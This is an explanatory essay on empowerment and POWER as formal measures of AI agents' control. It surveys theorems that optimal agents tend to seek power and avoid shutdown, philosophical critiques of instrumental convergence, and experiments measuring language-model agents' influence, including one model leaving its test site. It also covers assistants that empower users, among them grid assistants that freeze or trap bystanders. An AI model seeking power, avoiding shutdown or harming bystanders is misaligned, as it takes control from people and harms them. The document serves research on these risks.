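Even as a measure of control, empowerment can be wrong in very small worlds. Suppose an agent stands at a junction between two rooms and has to return to the junction after each visit. Its empowerment is 1 bit over any odd number of steps, because it can end up in either room, and zero over any even number, because it must be back at the junction. The agent's situation is the same in both cases, and the value keeps alternating however long the horizon is.

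In another pair of worlds, an agent first chooses one of two black rooms and then moves to one of two red rooms, where it stays. In the first world, each black room leads to a different red room. In the second, each black room leads to both. Empowerment is 1 bit in both worlds at every horizon, because the agent can reach exactly two rooms at each one. But the second world gives it more control. If one black room and one red room each contained a prize, the agent could always collect both in the second world, while in the first it might have to choose.

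Klyubin and colleagues had already allowed for a version of empowerment that counts the whole series of readings, not only the last one. That version gives the first world 1 bit, because the agent can follow two paths there, and the second world 2 bits, because it can follow four. POWER, a measure based on how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals, also ranks the second world higher.

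## Whether ordinary rewards already produce power-seeking

An agent rewarded for empowerment seeks control because its reward measures control. This reward would make little difference if capable agents with ordinary rewards sought just as much control to achieve their goals. The idea that such agents would seek control is called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued informally in 2012 that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival, resources and similar advantages, because these help with a wide range of final goals. Later researchers tried to prove the claim.

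### Average success over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and always knows which one it is in. A reward function *R* gives each state a number. The optimal value *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the most total reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards, if each step counts γ times as much as the one before. POWER averages this over many possible reward functions:

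$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, so POWER does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can go left to state A, where it is switched off and stays forever, or right to state B, after which it can stay put or move between B and C. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In A, the agent gets the same reward at every step, so its discounted total is 5 on average. Subtracting the present reward leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a POWER of 1/2. From B, the agent can settle in whichever of B and C has the higher reward. The larger of two such rewards is 2/3 on average, so B has a POWER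 of 2/3.

These figures depend on the choice of reward functions. If all of them rewarded only A, then A would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore start from any reward function they like, consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states, and let each version vote. With rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the vote at the fork is as follows:

| Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Better choice |
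|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is optimal in four of the six rows, and going left in two. Whatever the three numbers are, going right is optimal in at least as many rows as going left, because swapping the rewards of A and B turns every row that favors left into one that favors right. If γ is below 1/2, the agent in the fourth row discounts the reward at C too heavily to pass through B to reach it, so it goes left, and each direction is optimal in three rows.

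### The symmetry conditions

The proof requires the options on the larger side of the fork to contain a copy of those on the smaller side. This means that swapping pairs of states can turn every pattern of visits available on the smaller side into one available on the larger side. In the example, swapping A and B turns "stay in A for ever" into "stay in B for ever". The proof that the larger side tends to have more POWER also requires that the agent cannot return to the fork after choosing the smaller side. The proof that going to the larger side tends to be the better choice requires that the agent can reach each side only by choosing it at the fork.

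The copy has to be exact. Suppose chance moved the agent between B and C, so that it could not settle in either. Going right would then be worth the average of the two rewards in the long run. Of the six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three states, two would make left better, two would make right better and two would be ties. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make the conditions hard to meet.

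A second, more widely applicable theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Only the states where these agents end up affect that average. Designers often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit. If the agent could instead stay forever in any of several other states, most reward functions reward one of those more than shutdown, so the agent avoids shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, an agent that dies at once reaches only one "game over" screen, while one that stays alive can still reach thousands of other endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own score.

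The theorem guarantees only that "most" means at least half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises this minimum to three quarters for a toy world in which shutdown is one of four states where the agent can stay. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would favor Pac-Man dying immediately.

An action that leads to more POWER is not always the better one. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. The northern state gives access to everything the north-eastern state does and more. But for two thirds of random reward functions, the agent does better by going north-east, because the northern route is a detour.

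POWER can also overstate what a limited agent can do. Buying the right ticket would win the lottery, but a person who cannot identify that ticket does not have the power to win. For such agents, Turner and colleagues calculate POWER from the best plan the agent knows, so an agent can gain power by learning as well as by acquiring things. They describe a world with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one action among an astronomical number. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy states, and to 5/6 if it finds the other two.

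The 2019 theorems cover optimal policies in environments that the agent observes fully. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that systems learn in practice. But a system trained on a reward may not end up pursuing it, so counting reward functions does not show which goals training would produce.

### Random goals in the hall

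We can use the hall with four rooms to calculate how often an ordinary goal leads an agent to take control. Suppose an agent cares only about the last three bits it sees. Each of the eight possible endings has a random reward between 0 and 1, and deletion is worth 0. Only the workshop lets the agent choose the ending. The workshop, the noise room and the archive each carry a 10% risk of deletion, while the vault is safe but always ends in 000.

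The agent enters the workshop unless the reward for 000 is more than 0.9 times the reward for the highest-reward ending. This exception covers about 21% of random goals. Under the other 79%, the agent goes to the workshop to take control of the panel, even though it has no built-in drive to do so.

An empowered agent always goes there, and it also behaves differently once inside. Suppose a visitor offers to lock the panel permanently on one setting. An agent whose favorite ending is that setting loses nothing by accepting, since it wanted control only to produce that ending. The empowered agent would lose all 3 bits of its empowerment. The agent with a favorite ending would have gone to the vault and left the panel alone if the visitor had instead changed the vault's display to show that ending. A built-in drive therefore makes a difference when control does not help with the agent's goal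 and when the agent has already secured its goal.

### What most goals say about real agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help to achieve many different goals.
- Many agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many agents are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Warnings of catastrophe require the third claim, and he argues that the leading arguments for it fail. Whether a built-in drive would change an agent's behavior depends mostly on the second claim, which is weaker.

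One of his objections is that Turner and colleagues prove something about avoiding shutdown and only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. He argues that avoiding shutdown does not in itself make an agent dangerous, though it would make a dangerous agent harder to stop. He describes what they proved fairly, and they say themselves that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. But an agent that prevents people from switching it off has already taken some control from them, even if its goal is harmless.

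Thorstad also imagines designers replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem, entering Dreamland would then be optimal for most reassignments of reward. If state A in the example became 100 such states, one of them would have the highest reward in 98% of reassignments. So either the danger is easy to avoid, or counting states is a poor way to predict behavior.

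Thorstad has more sympathy for the second answer, because a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same. If all 100 gave the same reward, random reward functions would favor them only a third of the time, the same as when there was only one such state. The same reasoning weakens the Pac-Man result. Under most plausible goals, the thousands of ways to stay alive would fall into a few broad kinds, so the proportion of goals that favor survival could be far lower than one would expect from counting states.

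Thorstad's other objection is that most of the reward assignments being counted belong to agents that do not exist. An agent with rewards of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C switches itself off, and the other five ways of assigning those rewards have no effect on it. Those alternatives matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the values produces a robber, but that doesn't show that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more swaps that favor crime without making crime more likely.

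Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but say it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems cannot settle the matter because they do not model training. Thorstad expects capable systems to learn enough about morality to avoid the worst goals. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question does not show what it would do during a long task.

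### A partial defense of convergence

Other philosophers have questioned convergence even for agents with random goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that such agents would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their own desires, but he does not think they would generally seek power. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer others to interact with.

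*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Its model drops the assumption that agents add up rewards from state to state. An agent makes a series of choices that end in one of several outcomes, and each strategy gives it a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. A position confers more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries. The model treats the agent's goal as random, assuming only that no outcome is favored in advance, no goal is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything.

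Tarsney considers four meanings of "a wider range" and proves how a random agent would choose between two positions in each case:

| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More likely to choose it |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Almost certain to choose it |
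| A relabeled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least as likely to choose it |
| A relabeled copy, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | More likely to choose it |

Survival typically fits one of the first two rows. An agent that stays alive can still do nothing, which leads to roughly the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as if it had died. Free information also never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. Such an agent may also take risks to gain power. If its present position is worth 0.6 to it and a more powerful one is worth 0.8, it will accept up to a 25% risk of ending up with nothing.

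But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither of the resulting positions is more powerful in any of these senses. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with all but one of the outcomes prefers the first position, because it can be certain of a good result there but has at most a 4/5 chance in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance is 3/5 instead of 1/2. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose.

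Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is an exception, because no other position can serve any goal better. Tarsney concludes that convergence would be very informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, but much less informative about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices. He does not argue that real systems will have random goals, or that gaining power has to leave someone else worse off. For example, if everyone at a table would accept any pizza topping that someone suggested, each person would have absolute power over the toppings.

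Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in a reply to their critics, hold that instrumental convergence suggests AI systems will seek power and self-preservation. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version of the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent preserves its utility function if it judges the future by its present one, so whether an agent preserves its goals seems to depend on how it evaluates the future.

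Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing what an agent wants. It largely disappears for an agent that maximises empowerment, because that objective is known and favours control. Thorstad's point about hypothetical agents does not apply to such an agent, although his question of how far it would go remains open.

### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that a perfect reward-maximiser already has a drive for empowerment. They write that universal agents seek power as a direct consequence of maximising empowerment, as well as a means to reward. If they are right, the distinction between these two kinds of power-seeking would also matter less.

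Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Instead of searching every possible future, Self-AIXI predicts its own actions. It combines many candidate policies into a weighted mixture, ζ, and chooses the action with the highest value if it goes on behaving as ζ predicts. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty, with weight λ, for the difference between ζ and the optimal policy, π\*. They then break variational empowerment into two parts:

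$$\mathcal{E}_\phi=\max_{q_\phi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}D\left(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i\right)\right]+\mathcal{I}(z_k;h)$$

Here *z*ₖ is the agent's next *k* actions and *h* is the history that results. The first part is minus the divergence between the optimal policy, π\*, and the agent's prediction of itself, ζ. The second is the mutual information between those actions and that history. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π\* and the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment is then at its maximum, and that AIXI therefore maximises empowerment.

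The conclusion does not follow, because the divergence measures only how far the guesser in a variational estimate falls short of a perfect one. In the earlier example with four action sequences, a perfect guesser would raise the estimate from 1.85 to 2 bits without giving the agent any more control. The guesser could also be perfect if the agent always took the same sequence, but the information would then be zero because the sequence was already known.

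AIXI is much closer to the agent that always takes the same sequence. It picks the action with the highest value and has no need to randomise, so in a predictable world its actions carry no information. In a noisy world, its later actions can depend on what it sees, so its actions and observations can share information. This doesn't necessarily mean that it controls anything. If an agent in the noise room copied each coin flip with its next press, its presses would share plenty of information with its history but control nothing.

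Hayashi and Takahashi define the last term as a maximum over all the ways the agent could act, which is empowerment in the usual sense. Under that definition, the term does not vanish for a deterministic policy, but it depends on the agent's situation and not on how well the agent predicts itself, so reducing the divergence does not increase it. Their substitutions also make the information zero when *k* is 1, because they give an action the same probability before and after its result is known.

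The hall provides a counterexample. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 1 each time it sees a 0. It enters the vault, where it expects a total reward of 12, because the risk at the door reduces the expected reward from the workshop to 10.8, even if the panel there is full of zeros. Self-AIXI could learn to predict this choice perfectly, which would reduce the divergence to zero. But it would have no empowerment in the vault, although the workshop offered 3 bits.

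Hayashi and Takahashi call the divergence term an established term of Self-AIXI, but they also state that setting λ to 0 gives back the original version, which has no such penalty. They add that the penalty can have no effect on the agent's choice when the optimal policy is deterministic.

Some of the paper's claims still hold. An agent with an added bonus for real empowerment would seek control even when control brought no other reward. Hayashi and Takahashi describe two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which offers more possible actions. They suggest that a purely reward-driven agent might be indifferent between the two, while an empowered one would choose the region with more actions. AIXI would often choose that region too, but this would be instrumental power-seeking, because the extra actions might bring more reward later.

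The paper also warns that an AI scientist might seek power out of pure curiosity. This is plausible because power can give access to new information, which is why the knowledge-seeking agent took over the panel when one setting opened a new archive. But the paper treats curiosity and empowerment as nearly the same drive, whereas in the original hall the two drives lead an agent to different rooms.

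### Measuring influence in language-model agents

Empowerment can also serve as a measurement without being anyone's objective. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use it to assess language models that browse websites and operate software. They measure effective empowerment, which is the influence an agent's actions have under the policy it actually follows:

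$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t;s_*\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here *a*ₜ is the agent's action in state *s*ₜ, and *s*₍\*₎ is the state a random number of steps later. Researchers can calculate this in a small world by counting what follows each action. That fails with text, because two differently worded descriptions of the same state look like two states. Song and colleagues therefore train a program called EELMA to estimate it:

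$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(o_t,a_t)\cdot\psi(o_*)-\phi(o_t)\cdot\psi(o_*)\right]$$

1. A language model converts the agent's observations and actions into lists of numbers.
2. One network, φ, processes the present observation, with or without the action. Another, ψ, processes a later observation.
3. Training raises the score of later observations that really followed and lowers the score of ones taken from other runs.
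4. The program subtracts the score without the action from the score with it, and averages the result over many steps.

The difference approximates how much the action helps predict the future. If a page is 40% likely to appear after a certain click and 10% likely when the click is unknown, the click accounts for log₂4, or 2 bits.

Song and colleagues checked the estimates in small grids and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. The correlation with the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. Agents in grids with movable boxes had more effective empowerment than agents in grids with fixed ones, as in Klyubin and colleagues' early experiments. Varied wording had little effect on the accuracy of the estimates in the grids, but in the Tower of Hanoi it lowered the average estimate to 0.025 bits, compared with a true value of 0.295.

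Effective empowerment generally rose with skill. When the researchers stopped asking a model to reason before each move, its effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. A longer memory raised both effective empowerment and reward. The researchers also compared four models in WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents. The correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four kinds of site. It was only 0.39 when they pooled all the sites and models, though none of the five simpler measures they tried exceeded 0.16.

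Song and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect such a relation. They adapt a theorem showing that, for far-sighted agents whose possible rewards are spread evenly over the states, the minimum average reward rises with effective empowerment. Like POWER, this result averages over goals that nobody has chosen, so it is weak evidence about any one agent's goals. A skilful agent can also score zero on empowerment if it always clicks the same correct link on a given page, because its click is then predictable from the page. The agents in these tests had many different tasks, which gave them reasons to act differently in the same situation.

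### High scores without useful control

On the shopping site, effective empowerment had no clear relation to reward. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could reach the right pages but had trouble reasoning about prices. On the copy of the discussion site Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B scored about as high on effective empowerment as two other models but did poorly at its tasks. In 43 of 106 runs, it left the test site for outside pages, often on the real Reddit. Its actions still affected what it saw next, which is what effective empowerment measures, but they did not help with the task.

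The researchers also tested three sizes of Qwen model on simulated customer service. In the airline tasks, the score rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, as did the reward. In the retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, the score fell with size. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid command and received many kinds of error message. Each message depended on the command, so the mutual information was real, but it reflected influence over the error messages rather than over the shop. An agent trained to maximise this score could presumably raise it in the same way, much as the empowered agent in the vault could use a delusion box to display its own presses.

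In the case closest to power-seeking, the researchers changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them on a login page before it could start its task. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. It failed on all 20 runs without that memory, and GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182 runs.

Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure includes some estimation error, but the difference was statistically significant. EELMA had detected an action that gave the agent much more access, although nobody had labeled it as important and it brought no reward of its own. In monitoring, a sudden rise in the score could prompt a person to check what the agent had just gained.

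GPT-4o's login is not evidence that it wanted control, because the agent had to log in to do its assigned work. The WebArena instructions that the researchers reproduce also give the address of a page with login details. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking. The models that failed to log in may have had just as much reason to do so but lacked the ability. An agent that used a login its task did not require would be better evidence.

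## Giving the options to people instead

A designer could have an AI maximise the empowerment of the person it works for instead of its own. Taking over the panel in the workshop would add nothing to such an agent's score, but letting the person use it would add up to 3 bits.

The main advantage is that the assistant does not have to know what the person wants. Suppose someone at the panel wants one of its eight settings, but the buttons are jammed. An assistant that is 60% sure which setting the person wants can enter it, with a 40% chance of being wrong. If it frees the buttons instead, the person can choose any setting and change it later. This matters because people's goals change and nobody can identify them with certainty, as Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

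Rewarding an assistant for the person's options also gives it a reason to leave the person able to act, because it loses reward when the person's actions stop making a difference. An assistant rewarded for satisfying preferences could do everything itself, or change the preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

### Early versions

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the proposal as a combination of three rules of thumb that need no language, including keeping the human's empowerment high. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues, including Polani, added human empowerment to an assistant's reward. Their program simulated random futures and measured how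 varied the final states were, rather than calculating the channel capacity.

In 2022 Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded an assistant for the number of states another agent could reach. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) describes one of their tests, in which the assistant opened a door and stepped aside so the other agent could collect a large reward at the end of a tunnel. When the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the way, because the other agent would have few choices in the tunnel. An agent maximising its own empowerment in the hall with four rooms would likewise stay in the hall rather than go through a door, so an assistant maximising a person's empowerment might hold the doors shut.

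*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made the objective practical for larger worlds by using effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. Its program learns to estimate this by contrasting possible futures, as EELMA does for language-model agents. Most of this early work used grids and simple video games.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

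Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. The paper addresses a common complaint about coding assistants, that a programmer accepts a long block of code and then has to repair the part where the assistant guessed wrong. Its method, Empower, trains the assistant to write what is obvious and then stop.

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
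2. Have a language model estimate the probability of the text that really came next, without showing it the problem the program solves.
3. Find the longest continuation with a total probability above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold that the designer chooses.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation and nothing after it.

With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above 0.80. Suppose the next four tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.9. Their product is 0.83, so the assistant learns to write all four. If the fifth has a probability of 0.3, the product falls to 0.25, and the assistant leaves that token to the programmer.

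The entropy of the programmer's next token is an upper limit on empowerment, because the token can't carry more information than that about the rest of the program. Predictable text has low entropy, so the assistant can write it without taking much influence away from the programmer. But a choice can count as influential by this measure without mattering much. A variable name, for example, is hard to predict and recurs throughout the program, although any other name would usually do.

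Ellis and colleagues trained three small models on another language model's attempts to solve 4,138 programming problems. In the first tests, on 554 new problems, a language model also took the programmer's role. This simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own. It solved problems 192% more often on average with Empower than with an assistant given ordinary fine-tuning. Empower also did best on a score that falls as the programmer reads and writes more tokens. A correct program would score 0.93 instead of 1 if the programmer had to read 200 suggested tokens and write 100.

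Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One used Empower with a much looser threshold, η = 4, and the other was the same model without special training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
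| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Eleven of the 18 also found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. The study shows that people liked an assistant that interrupted less, but not that empowerment was the reason. They might have liked any assistant that made fewer and shorter suggestions. The training also didn't measure whether anyone's options had grown. It only taught the model to imitate predictable text, not to plan how to increase a person's influence.

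### Empowerment for everyone

Cannell wants to use the objective for AI far more capable than people. He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with nearly every long-term goal. If that is right, an AI that gives people power will help them with their own long-term goals, whatever those turn out to be. Cannell also expects any advanced AI to need a model of itself and others, and a way to estimate how much influence each has. A selfish AI and an altruistic one would then differ mainly in whose influence they include in the calculation, so any technical obstacle to building the altruistic kind would also apply to the selfish kind.

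The similarity is also dangerous, because a small mistake about whose influence counts could turn one objective into the other. Ellis and colleagues accept that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeking agent, though they think their own work does not pose that risk because it focuses on collaboration with people. Cannell expects the best long-term plans for most goals to converge on a single path. This starting point is weaker than he suggests because, as Tarsney showed, different goals can favor different options when a choice opens some possibilities and closes others.

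In a comment on the essay, Charlie Steiner objected that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that long-term planning favors saving. He suggested giving the AI the same preference for the present that people have, or using learned human values for short-term matters and empowerment for the rest. Either fix loses some of the proposal's original appeal, because the AI again has to learn what people want.

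Another commenter doubted that an AI would learn a usable concept of empowerment, and asked how one would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. The commenter also compared two things an AI might do on a Monday. It could gather resources to give to a person on Tuesday, or brainwash the person into wanting more power from Tuesday onwards. Both raise the person's later influence, and the first does not obviously score higher under the formula.

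Cannell replied that a superhuman AI could empower people more effectively by creating wealth for them than by brainwashing them. That reply covers only cases where changing the person is the slower method. He expects that our minds may eventually limit our empowerment and that the AI would then try to change them. He thinks instrumental convergence makes such changes likely to serve our long-term interests. He also argues that the values that differ most from empowerment are the most likely to drift, so locking them into an AI could be disastrous. The commenter answered that those are the values that decide whether a future is worth having.

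### People who are not the user

An assistant that empowers its user may take options away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 400 randomly generated 5-by-5 grids. Each contained a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that blocked the way. The user and the bystander walked to their own goals. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither assistant got any reward for the bystander's empowerment.

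They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of grids in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than random actions would have.

| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
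| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, with no body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows but not in the last two. In the worst grids, one assistant stopped on the bystander's goal and another stood in a narrow gap it had made out of boxes. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user. This third assistant only failed to help, but a random one would sometimes have moved the box by luck, so the percentages include neglect as well as harm.

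Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant's reward came from simulated futures in which the bystander moved at random. That reward already accounted for the movements, so freezing the bystander increased it less.

If this explanation is right, the low figure of 27% depends on how the researchers estimated empowerment. An unpredictable neighbor adds noise to a person's influence, as the visitor does in the workshop by reversing some of the presses. An assistant would have a reason to freeze the bystander if it calculated how much noise that would remove. The comparison may also make the assistant in the last row look better than it should, because a random assistant that can freeze people presumably does so now and then, which leaves the bystander with less empowerment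 to lose.

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. Rewarding the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. They gave both people equal weight and note that the method provides no way to determine the right weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.

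### Options that nobody wants

The assistant can also give the right person the wrong options. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues analyse this with three measures of how much power a person has. **Individual power**, which comes from Heitzig and Potham, measures how likely the person would be to attain each of a set of possible goals if they pursued it. **Goal revelation** is the amount that an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. The third measure is empowerment. They prove that the three form a chain:

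$$B\;\leq\;I(G;\xi)\;\leq\;I(A\to\xi)\;\leq\;\mathcal{E}$$

Goal revelation, *I*(*G*; ξ), is the information that the course of events ξ carries about a person's goal *G*. If people usually attain the goal they pursue, and no outcome satisfies two goals, an observer can usually tell the goal from the outcome, so goal revelation is at least *B*, a minimum calculated from individual power. A goal can affect events only through the person's actions *A*, so goal revelation cannot exceed the information that flows from those actions to events, *I*(*A* → ξ). Empowerment, ℰ, is the maximum of this flow over all possible behavior, so it is at least as large as the other three quantities.

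High individual power thus guarantees some empowerment, but a person can have high empowerment and still be unable to reach any of their goals. In the paper's example, a person has three steps and might want any of four outcomes, and the assistant must choose between two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches that affect nothing else, and it blocks all four outcomes. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives eight choices per step and 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. The second interface lets the person bring about any one of the four outcomes at any of the three steps, or none at all. That makes 13 possible courses of events, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment therefore supplies the useless board, and adding more switches would raise the board's empowerment further.

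Rewarding goal revelation instead would not solve the problem. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, and an interface gives them the one they want 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that is unrelated to the goal. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires, a person who wants tea gets coffee, and vice versa. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits because an observer who knows about the swap can still work out what each person wanted, even though nobody ever gets it. This assumes that people do not adapt, since a person who noticed the swap could press the other button.

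These examples show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no wires were crossed. The best state was the same under empowerment and goal revelation 58% of the time, and under goal revelation and the minimum *B* 42% of the time. Both rates are far above chance for 50 states, but the environments excluded both kinds of failure by design.

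The theory could also be used to monitor a system already in use. From the system's logs, a company could estimate how often users attain the goal they pursue and how many of the possible goals a typical session satisfies, intended or not. These estimates give a lower bound on goal revelation. For example, if each user pursues one of four equally likely goals, users succeed 90% of the time, and each session satisfies one goal on average, goal revelation is at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits. A fall in this figure could be an early sign that users are losing influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on it, because that would corrupt the measurement. They do not claim that any of their measures is a safe objective by itself.

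### Counting the goals people could attain

Heitzig and Potham do propose an objective. For each possible goal *g*, they estimate a person's capability *C*(*g*), which is the probability of attaining the goal if the person pursued it, reduced for delay. The estimate allows for mistakes. They then combine the capabilities into individual power *I*, and combine everyone's individual power into a total *P*:

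$$I_h=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h(g)^{\zeta}\qquad\qquad P=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here *h* stands for a person. A person who can reach any of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits, as in the workshop. The exponent ζ makes reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham favor, two certain goals are worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth 0 bits.

The total *P* protects people who have little power. Suppose two people share a panel of four lamps. Their empowerment sums to 4 bits whether each controls two lamps or one controls all four, so an assistant that maximised the sum would have no reason to prefer one split over another. With ξ = 1, *P* is 1 when they share equally and about −0.1 when one person has everything. If two people have 1 bit each, taking away one person's bit lowers *P* however much the other gains. The full objective similarly penalises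 inequality over time and uncertainty about the future. The AI also maximises it only softly, favouring better actions without always taking the one that scores highest, in case the measure is wrong.

Heitzig and Potham work out what such an AI would do in several simple situations. It would sometimes ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of a goal by 1%, asking once raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. The AI would also make binding promises, because people can plan better when they know how it will act.

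It would also limit the menu, whereas an AI that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible. For someone who is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option, the best menu has 19 options. Heitzig and Potham present the limit as a way to avoid overwhelming people. But with 19 options, that person would pick the wrong one 47% of the time, so the formula seems to allow a lot of error in exchange for variety. A higher ζ would shorten the menu.

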